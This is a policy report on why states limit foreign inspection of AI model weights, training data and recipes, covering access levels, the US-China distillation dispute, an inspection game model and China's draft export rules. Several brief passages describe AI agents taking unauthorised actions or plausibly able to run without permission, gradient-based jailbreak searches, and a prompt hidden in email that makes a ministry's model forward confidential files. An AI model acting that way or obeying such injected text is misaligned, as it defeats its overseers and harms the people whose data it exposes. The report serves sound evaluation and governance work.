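# Limits on inspecting model weights and training data in international AI safety evaluation

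## What would an inspector of an AI model want to see?

International AI safety evaluation means testing one country's AI model on behalf of another country to find out whether the model is dangerous. The United States and China are the most important pair. In May 2026, their presidents agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, after two years without official talks on the subject. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests that the dialogue could cover evaluation methods and the tests each side expects before a model's release. Any promises that come out of such talks will have to be checked. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that goodwill is not enough, because a government may see a strategic gain in cheating. One check they consider is for countries to evaluate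 each other's models.

An inspector of an AI model could ask for its weights, its training data, and the engineering choices behind it. Owners guard all three, for somewhat different reasons.

### Weights, training data and the recipe

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, is a very long calculation. The computer converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with billions or trillions of stored numbers, called the model weights, to produce a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds in some text, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody can yet tell from the weights what the finished model is able to do, so people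 have to test it.

A model's weights, together with the code to run them, are the working model. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes how American companies have traditionally kept their weights private, running the models on their own servers and selling access through an interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer permanently loses control of the weights once it publishes them. A leak would have much the same effect.

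The size of the file makes a leak easy. Engineers also call weights "parameters" and describe a model's size by counting them. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte:

2,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop. At two bytes per weight the file would be 4 terabytes, and at half a byte it would be 1 terabyte. Copying the 2-terabyte file over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a larger open-weight model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

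Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. That estimate draws on 2024 figures, and the cost for a leading model in 2026 is very likely higher. An arms inspector doesn't acquire a missile by measuring it, but an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model and needs only enough chips to run it.

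Training data is the text, images, code, human feedback and practice tasks from which a model learned. If a developer trains on 30 trillion tokens of text at about four bytes each, for example, the text alone takes up 120 terabytes, sixty times the size of the weights above. That size gives some protection against copying, but developers may still be unwilling or unable to share the data. Bucknall and colleagues note that human feedback is expensive to collect, that Meta can train on its users' posts and Google on YouTube, and that privacy law may forbid handing personal data to anyone else. Some developers may also prefer secrecy because it shields them from copyright claims. A model built with government help could have learned from official records that no state would let a foreigner read.

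An inspector still has good reasons to ask for the training data. It can help them learn whether the developer removed dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, and interpret test results. Bucknall and colleagues recall that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a specialised graphics language. The drawing is less impressive given that people have posted many animal drawings in that language online, and the training data may have included them.

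The core engineering parameters are the model's design and recipe: its architecture (the number and width of its layers of calculation, and how they are connected), its size, the mixture of data, the training settings and the training code. Despite the name, they are different from the trillions of parameters just counted. They would fit in a folder of documents and code, and an experienced engineer could memorize a good part of them. They are valuable because they save computing. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that holds, a developer who obtained a recipe 16 months ahead of its own could match its present performance with a quarter of the chips. The estimate covers algorithmic progress of all kinds, so no single technique would save that much. Still, the potential savings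 explain why OpenAI left the architecture out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape".

### What a safety evaluation asks

A safety evaluation looks for dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies and weak safeguards.

Most testing programmes look first at what a model can do. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes that evaluators test before release whether a model can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, or deceive and manipulate people. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they often ask for a "helpful-only" version, one that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. When the ordinary version refuses, they learn little about what it could do if someone got past the refusal.

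Tendencies concern what a model does when nobody has asked for harm. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions during controlled cybersecurity tests, a case that Dong cites. Measuring tendencies is the least mature part of the field. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

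Safeguards include refusal training, filters that screen requests and answers, and monitoring of agents as they work. An evaluator can test them by comparing the model with and without them, or by trying to break them.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, asked whether AI agents inside four American companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without permission. This meant considering the agents' abilities (means), their tendencies (motive) and the safeguards around them (opportunity) together. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small operation of this kind, but lacked the means to make it hard to shut down.

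An inspector also needs some way to establish that the model being tested is the one in use. A developer might submit a cautious version for testing and release a more useful, less cautious one, in which case the inspection would have examined the wrong model.

### Levels of access

How much of this an evaluator can do depends on how much access to the model's internals the owner allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classifies access as black-box, grey-box or white-box.

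Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. A tester might ask for help breaking into a power company's network, using several hundred different wordings, and count how often the model gives usable help. Outside evaluators often get only this kind of access, and only for a short time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week.

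Partial access, which Charnock and colleagues call "grey-box", adds selected readings or controls. The simplest reading is the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model complies with a forbidden request one time in 50. A tester who sends the request 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times) of seeing only refusals. With access to the probabilities, the tester may see on the first try that the opening word of a compliant answer had a 2% chance. Sharing these probabilities also carries a risk for the developer, because a skilled analyst can use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

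Fine-tuning through an interface is another kind of partial access. The evaluator uploads examples, the developer's servers train a copy of the model a little further on them, and the evaluator tests the result without receiving the weights. If a small set of examples removes the model's refusals, the model already had the dangerous ability before the fine-tuning.

Visible reasoning is harder to classify. Many current models write working notes before they answer, and developers may hide these from customers. Charnock and colleagues count access to the raw notes as black-box access, because the model outputs them as text. In practice, though, the owner has to decide separately to release them, as with the other partial forms of access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released them for METR's risk report.

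White-box access lets the evaluator examine, run and alter the weights and the model's internal activity. For example, a researcher can feed the model true and false statements, record its internal activity, and look for a pattern that separates the two. The researcher can then watch for that pattern while the model answers questions about its own conduct. The evaluator does not need a copy of the weights for this. The owner can keep them on its own servers or invite the evaluator on site, and engineers hope that secure enclaves (protected parts of a processor that hide data even from the machine's operator) will make such arrangements safer. A determined evaluator might still reconstruct parts of the model from detailed internal readings.

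Documents and staff interviews can give an inspector information that the model itself cannot. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such disclosures vary in detail. For training data, Charnock and colleagues describe a range from a list of excluded topics, through the share of material with both peaceful and harmful uses, to controlled searches of the dataset itself. The least detailed disclosure is a bare statement. METR once had to take on trust OpenAI's attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own internal results.

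### Who is inspecting whom

Most of what people have learned about access to AI models comes from companies dealing with their own governments or with private auditors, and many of those lessons do not apply to states inspecting each other.

A government can pass a law requiring companies on its soil to disclose information, and its courts can punish a false statement or a leaked secret. It may choose not to use that power. The American review of new models is voluntary, and MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, noted in August that the public knew little about it, except that it apparently left out open-weight models. But the government could still require disclosure, and it and the companies are broadly on the same side against foreign rivals.

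*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors see model internals, training processes and governance records and interview staff, with confidentiality agreements and on-site reading to protect company secrets. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced something close to this, "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Such access depends on the company's consent, however. In METR's earlier exercise with four companies, any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. Consent is easier to give because METR sells no competing model and works under a contract that a court can enforce.

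Neither support exists between two states. No court can compel them to disclose information or compensate them for a leak. A state that suspects it was shown a doctored model can do little more than complain or walk out. The inspector may also be a competitor, or report to a government that wants its own companies to win. According to Dong, Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models from the interests of those companies, and Washington finds little comfort in a safety pledge that no outsider has verified. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also reported that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. After that finding, Congress will not readily let Chinese engineers examine American weights.

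States also need a stricter check than private auditors have so far provided. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, but a state inspecting a rival has to assume deliberate, well-funded deception. The inspecting state also has its own secrets to protect. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain sensitive knowledge about building one, and running it on the rival's computers could reveal that knowledge.

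Secrecy causes problems in even the friendliest of these relationships. When METR assessed in late 2026 how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it had unusually deep access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Giving an inspector more access makes the inspection more reliable but also reveals more of the owner's secrets.

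## Why would a state refuse to show weights and training data to foreigners?

A government that turns away a rival's AI inspectors may be hiding a violation, but it may also have honest reasons. It may fear that inspectors will copy the model, learn how strong or weak the country's AI is, or find flaws to exploit later. The training data may contain material the government wants to keep private, and the country's armed forces may use the same model. The government may also object to foreign inspection on principle.

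### Copying the model

Once an inspector has copied a model's weights, the owner cannot get them back. The US government has studied a similar loss of control, which occurs when developers deliberately publish weights. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, points out that a rival can run downloaded weights on its own machines, where the developer cannot tell when or how it uses them. The rival also avoids the cost of training the model, so it needs fewer of the advanced chips that American export controls try to keep from it. It can also study the model's design. According to a submission that NTIA cites, leading Chinese laboratories used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own, with similar performance.

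This argument weighs against giving anyone a copy, but much less against letting an inspector examine the model on the owner's premises and leave with nothing. A copied model also becomes outdated. Reuters wrote in July 2026 that the abilities of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came close to those of leading American models. When the gap is that small, stealing a model probably saves the thief months rather than years. But a model that can break into power networks keeps that ability as it ages, so the owner of a dangerous model still has good reason to worry.

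### Revealing strength or weakness

Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on armaments would have required. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1932 Admiralty memorandum warning that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack. If the French saw how poorly equipped Britain was to keep the promise, they would stop relying on it.

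An AI inspection could expose the same kind of gap, for example by showing that a national champion's unreleased model is well behind what the company's announcements imply. A state might also want to hide a model that is better than its rivals assume, because revealing it could bring tighter controls on chips or push the rivals to spend more.

Anyone can test a released model, so much of this information is already public and the worry is mainly about unreleased models. Inspection could even help a state whose strength is real but doubted. Coe and Vaynman set that possibility aside by assuming that a state will already have published anything to its advantage, so inspectors can find only what hurts it. That assumption seems too strong for AI, because outsiders often can't tell whether a high score reflects real ability or practice on the test, and they would believe a rival's inspector more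 readily than the company itself.

### Helping an attacker

A tester with only black-box access has to guess which wordings will get past a model's refusals. A tester with the weights can run a program that calculates which change to each word of a request would most raise the probability of a compliant answer, makes that change, and repeats until the model complies. If the model reads incoming email for a government ministry, a rival could hide a wording found this way in a message and make the model forward confidential files.

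Inspections can put the site at risk as well as the model. Coe and Vaynman recount that the CIA penetrated United Nations inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Chinese officials have a similar fear today. They are deeply worried that Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity professionals, could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials with this worry will not readily let American specialists near the computers that run China's best models.

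Companies pay people to find flaws in their models so that they can try to fix them. Whether an inspection helps or harms the model's owner depends on whether the inspector reports everything. A hired auditor has reason to do so, because it could otherwise lose its contract and reputation. A foreign intelligence service would be tempted to keep the most useful flaws for itself, and the owner would have no way of knowing.

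### What the training data would show

Governments increasingly treat large stores of data as a national asset. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) gives the example of a country's financial transactions, health records and telephone metadata. A model trained on them might detect a turn in the economy, a disease outbreak or a protest movement before human analysts do. A foreigner who could search that data would learn about the country as well as the model.

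Training records can also incriminate a developer by showing what hardware it used. A log listing thousands of chips that the United States forbids Chinese companies to buy could bring penalties on the developer and its suppliers. The training data may also contain another company's work. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with a second OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from Alibaba. The researchers published this openly, but a company that had done the same in breach of a supplier's terms would not want an inspector to find the data.

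A safety inspector does not need to see most of this. To learn whether the data includes detailed work on pathogens, an inspector can search for that and ignore the rest. No state is likely to sign a safety agreement that obliges it to hand over evidence against its own companies, though it is fair to ask why such an agreement should protect smuggling or broken contracts.

### The distillation dispute

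Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers everywhere do it, often to turn their own large models into small, cheap ones. The dispute between the US and Chinese governments is about Chinese companies that distil American models. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training a competitor without permission.

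Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling their models on a large scale. The White House took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Uren doubted that the government's plan would frighten anyone in China (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

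In July, US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from an American official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters, so only the American account is public.

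On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. Their central charge, quoted in CyberScoop, is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (SecureWorld, 2026) list the allegations against each company.

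| Company | What the American agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, which fed its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges since mid-2025, including Claude Fable 5 outputs for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o outputs for Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models at customer service and agent work |
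| MiniMax | Taking reasoning and other training data from Claude and Gemini models for its M2 model, and switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release |
| StepFun | Taking reasoning and coding ability from Claude and GPT-5 models in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 to develop step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies also allege that the companies opened fraudulent accounts, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and sent requests through resellers that make the customer hard to trace. DeepSeek allegedly got models to write out their reasoning step by step, which can teach the student model a method as well as an answer.

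Beijing rejected the accusations the next day. The Commerce Ministry called them groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li also objected that the agencies had provided no evidence, and cited the ministry's July statement that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

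There is no serious doubt that Chinese developers distil American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. These documents are better evidence than either government's statements because most of them come from the people doing the work. But papers about a few thousand examples do not establish that there were secret campaigns involving millions of exchanges. The public evidence for those campaigns is mainly statements by the agencies and the American companies.

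The Chinese government's role is less clear. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that this is an inference without direct evidence of state direction. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

The two sides disagree most about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and training the student model still requires computing power. The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for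 training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data that the company allegedly took. An inspector who could search DeepSeek's training data for text from American models could settle much of this dispute, which gives the company one more reason to refuse inspection.

The dispute also bears on black-box access, the mildest kind of inspection. Distillers have only this access, and they send a model questions and keep the answers, as safety evaluators do. An evaluation of 500 tasks with ten attempts at each produces 5,000 answers, as many as the Shanghai researchers selected from o1. The answers could also be unusually valuable to a state training its own model. An evaluator who tests the limits of a model's hacking ability, using a version without refusals, collects the model's best attack code and perhaps the reasoning behind it.

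Evaluation and distillation differ in scale, since the agencies allege extraction of billions of tokens, and an owner can cap the number of questions or keep the transcripts on its own machines. Even so, an owner might not be able to tell the two apart, because a large benchmarking effort can look much like a distillation campaign, as SecureWorld points out. The agencies advise companies to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, but to be open with safety researchers about any such changes. If an American company mistook a Chinese evaluator for a distiller, or pretended to, the evaluator would receive worse answers and conclude that the model was less dangerous than it is.

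### Military and intelligence uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states that want to limit the military uses don't want to give up the civilian ones. General-purpose AI is an extreme case. NTIA lists signal detection, target recognition, combat simulation and the control of drone swarms among the uses a foreign military could explore with an American open-weight model. It concedes that nobody knows how much such models add to what a military could do without them.

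Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). An American official could reasonably expect that anything a Chinese evaluator learned would reach the same researchers.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the danger of an inspection depends on what other secrets are kept alongside the thing inspectors want to check. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, which held few other secrets, but left out the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. AI has no such clean division, because a company may sell the same model to law firms and to an intelligence service. An inspector who studies how the model behaves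 for the law firms also learns a lot about how it behaves for the intelligence service. Negotiators could exempt the military versions and let inspectors examine only the commercial model they came from. This would protect real secrets, but a state could also use the exemption to hide the model that inspectors most need to see.

### Sovereignty and unequal burdens

Frazier defines AI sovereignty as domestic control over the data, computing power, skilled people and energy that AI requires. In the strong form of sovereignty, a country relies on no one else for any of these. Governments that pursue it regard dependence on foreigners as a weakness, and they would see a foreign body's right to inspect a national model, or to delay its release, as a new kind of dependence. A government that opens its models to one country will also find it harder to refuse others.

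American conduct towards Britain in 2026 gives some idea of how strong this feeling can be. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. Later that month the White House wanted American reviewers to see new models before the institute did, "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By October 12, Britain's AI minister was saying that the institute would keep its access before release, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). The hold was brief, and it was more about who should test first than whether Britain should test at all. But Britain is a close ally, and a rival should expect more resistance.

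Frazier thinks governments are wrong to guard their AI as a military asset, because this reduces cooperation and leads to the arms race they all feared. Frazier proposes agreements under which countries would share technology by default and have to justify withholding it, with inspections to check compliance, but admits that this means giving up some domestic control.

The same rule can also burden one side more than the other. If both countries had to show the weights of their best models, the country with the better model would reveal more and learn less. American companies mostly keep their weights private, while Chinese companies have published many of theirs, so the United States would lose more under this rule. A rule about training data might hurt China more, because inspectors could learn about distillation and chips from the data. Each government therefore has an incentive to propose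 the inspection that would hurt the other.

### When no level of inspection works

Coe and Vaynman offer a general theory of why such fears so often prevent agreements. Arms races are expensive, and two states could save money by agreeing to stop. They argue that fear of cheating doesn't explain why states usually fail to agree, because inspectors with enough access could catch any cheat. But inspectors also see other things. A deal therefore requires inspection that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal.

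A small example with invented numbers shows how the conditions can collide. One state promises not to build an AI model for attacking power networks. If it cheats and escapes detection, it gains 30. If inspectors catch it, it loses the benefits of the deal, worth 20. When the chance of detection is *p*, the expected gain from cheating is:

30 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* = 30 − 50*p*

This falls to zero when *p* is 60%, so any inspection has to catch more than 60% of violations. The inspecting state values the deal at 12. If an inspection gives it secrets worth more than 12, it does better to take the secrets and abandon the deal. The inspected state can foresee this and will refuse the inspection.

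| Form of inspection | Chance of detection | Expected gain from cheating | Value of secrets revealed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions through an interface | 30% | +15 | 4 | Cheating pays |
| Questions, fine-tuning and documents | 50% | +5 | 10 | Cheating pays |
| Direct examination of the weights | 70% | −5 | 25 | Inspector gains by leaving |
| Copies of the weights and data | 95% | −17.5 | 60 | Inspector gains by leaving |

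None of the four inspections works, because two catch too few violations and the other two reveal too many secrets. Compromise doesn't help, because the obstacle is this tradeoff rather than stubbornness.

Suppose engineers build a sealed machine, trusted by both sides, that runs agreed tests on the weights and displays only the results. It catches 70% of violations and reveals secrets worth 6. A state that cheats now has an expected loss of 5, the inspector has no reason to walk away, and the two states can sign. In the 1980s, American negotiators devised a similar solution for a Soviet missile factory, a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

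Making cheating less attractive can also make a deal possible. If the loss from getting caught were 40 instead of 20, the chance of detection would only have to exceed 43%, and questions, fine-tuning and documents would be enough.

The full model runs over many rounds and allows for a secret weapons programme to fail and for the inspected state to expel the inspectors and arm openly. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both states can arm. Surprisingly, the model implies that if inspection revealed only violations, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon and even if detection were imperfect. Methods that reveal less are therefore worth a great deal of effort.

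As evidence, Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together these account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but they are a small number of cases. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. The model also assumes that both states know the values of all its variables, when in reality they often misjudge them. States could misjudge badly with AI, since nobody can say with much confidence what a rival could do with a week's access to a model's internals.

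In Coe and Vaynman's theory, inspection is also harder when the thing to be limited is small, quick to produce and easy to confuse with civilian goods, as AI is. Battleships were none of these, and the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited them without inspections because spies could count the ships. A dangerous set of weights looks from the outside like any other file of the same size.

### Is the secrecy a pretext?

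A state can also use these reasons as a pretext to hide a violation, protect a company's profits or avoid embarrassment. There is historical evidence of states giving such reasons as pretexts and of states giving them sincerely.

A state may refuse inspection without hiding a violation. Iraq blocked inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the office in charge of his personal security, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. But Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials privately discuss whether the inspectors' latest demand would endanger the regime. Their fear was reasonable, because the United States was helping his domestic opponents. Iraq was not innocent, however, since it had earlier concealed most of its biological weapons programme and planned to resume work once sanctions ended.

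States can also use security as a pretext for refusing inspections. The Soviet military opposed inspections for decades on security grounds. In the 1980s the political leaders concluded that the generals were mostly protecting waste and incompetence, and they dropped the objection. Much of the secrecy had been a pretext, and the generals had used it on their own government as well as on the Americans.

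The US and Chinese governments have restricted, or considered restricting, foreign access to advanced AI models even when no inspector was asking for it. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone until the order was eased. China's Commerce Ministry has talked with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that officials also talked about making leaks of AI technology a national security offence. A country's own companies lose customers under such measures, so governments would be unlikely to consider them if their security concerns were only an excuse to keep inspectors out.

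Refusing inspection can't prevent copying of an open-weight model, because the developer has already published the weights. Any attacker can search them for flaws, and any rival can measure what the model can do. It would be pointless for China to stop Americans from examining the weights of Kimi K3, because anyone in the US can download them.

Developers usually publish the weights without the training data or the training recipe, so those remain secret. Having the weights of Kimi K3, for example, does not settle the allegation that Moonshot trained it on outputs from Claude. Unreleased models also remain secret, as do versions that an army has trained further for its own purposes. And China may stop publishing its best models. In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal experts proposed barring the most sensitive models from public release or restricting them to domestic use, according to a summary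 in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. If Beijing adopted that proposal, the fear of copying would again apply to the models that foreign inspectors most want to test.

When a company refuses to open its training data, outsiders can't easily tell whether its motive is honest. It may be protecting citizens' medical records, hiding the fact that the data includes a million answers from Claude, or both. A government has many legitimate reasons to stop foreigners from browsing the whole dataset, but far fewer to refuse a search, run by its own engineers under observation, for instructions on making a pathogen more contagious.

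## Which laws already restrict what a foreign inspector may see?

Even if a government agrees to a foreign inspection, a developer may break the law by showing the inspector its model. Export controls, data laws and secrecy rules apply to inspectors as well as customers, and legislators wrote most of them without safety inspections in mind. China's newest rules deal with AI models directly but are still in draft.

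### China's draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment, and as of early December the ministries did not appear to have published a final version.

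The draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on what *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) calls "national key sensitive data". The Chinese term is "core data", the most protected grade under China's Data Security Law. This grade includes data bearing on national security and vital parts of the economy. The draft would also ban exports of AI-driven tools that generate malicious code, and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

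Leading commercial models would more often fall on the restricted list, meaning their export requires a licence. A model is restricted if it meets any one of three criteria. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar Power* (2026) reported the first, a threshold of 2 trillion parameters. Rong (2026), in *Nowhere to Run: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, lists the other two, 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and a place among the world's ten most capable models. A model of any size is also restricted if its developer trained it on "important data", the grade below core data.

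The size and computing thresholds catch different models. Engineers estimate the computing used in training as six times the number of weights active for each token, times the number of training tokens. Many large models are sparse, which means that they use only a small share of their weights for any one token. Take an invented model with 2 trillion weights, of which 100 billion are active at a time, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

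6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is less than a fifth of the computing threshold, but the model is large enough to need a licence anyway. The ranking test could cover much smaller models, but it would be awkward to apply because a model's rank changes whenever a competitor releases something better.

According to Rong, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft would have little effect on most of them, because it exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it would not be exempt. A company that wanted to publish a restricted model in future would need a licence, but the ministry promises to grant these automatically.

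The draft is milder than some ideas that regulators discussed with Alibaba and other companies in the summer. Those included limits on sending key training data abroad and on foreign downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Even then, the regulators intended to let foreign customers keep using the models.

The October draft makes the same distinction between using a model and receiving it. In *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a ministry spokesperson says the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to abroad.

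| What a foreigner receives | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers through an API (a programming interface), app or website | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version that runs on a local device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that the developer has already published | Outside the controls |
| Weights that the developer publishes for the first time | Licence required, granted automatically |
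| A model running on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence required, with automatic approval possible |
| An unpublished model installed on someone else's servers abroad | Licence required |

A foreign evaluator could therefore query even a restricted model without needing a Chinese export licence. If the evaluator wanted the unpublished weights on a machine in London or Washington, the developer would have to apply for a licence. The ministry's list of cases for easier licensing includes work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources, but not safety inspections. The ministry also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. Negotiators could ask for similar treatment for an inspection.

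One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately and applies until the final catalogue comes into force. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. A company must name the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose. The ministry says it aims to learn what exporters want to send abroad and to prevent risks, according to CCTV News' *Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026).

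The clause on foreign control is probably partly a response to the case of Manus, an AI agent company that started in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal.

Registration has not stopped all exports. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within days of the announcement, according to *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account was defending the policy, but its report is consistent with the draft's lenient treatment of open-source models.

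### Does showing the weights count as exporting them?

An American inspector might examine a model in Hangzhou on the developer's own machines and take home only a page of notes. This is probably not an export under the catalogue, because the weights never leave China. It also meets none of the three named triggers for registration, because the inspector gets no ownership, licence or control. But the notes could be an export if they recorded enough of the model's design, and the ministry could still require registration by issuing a notice.

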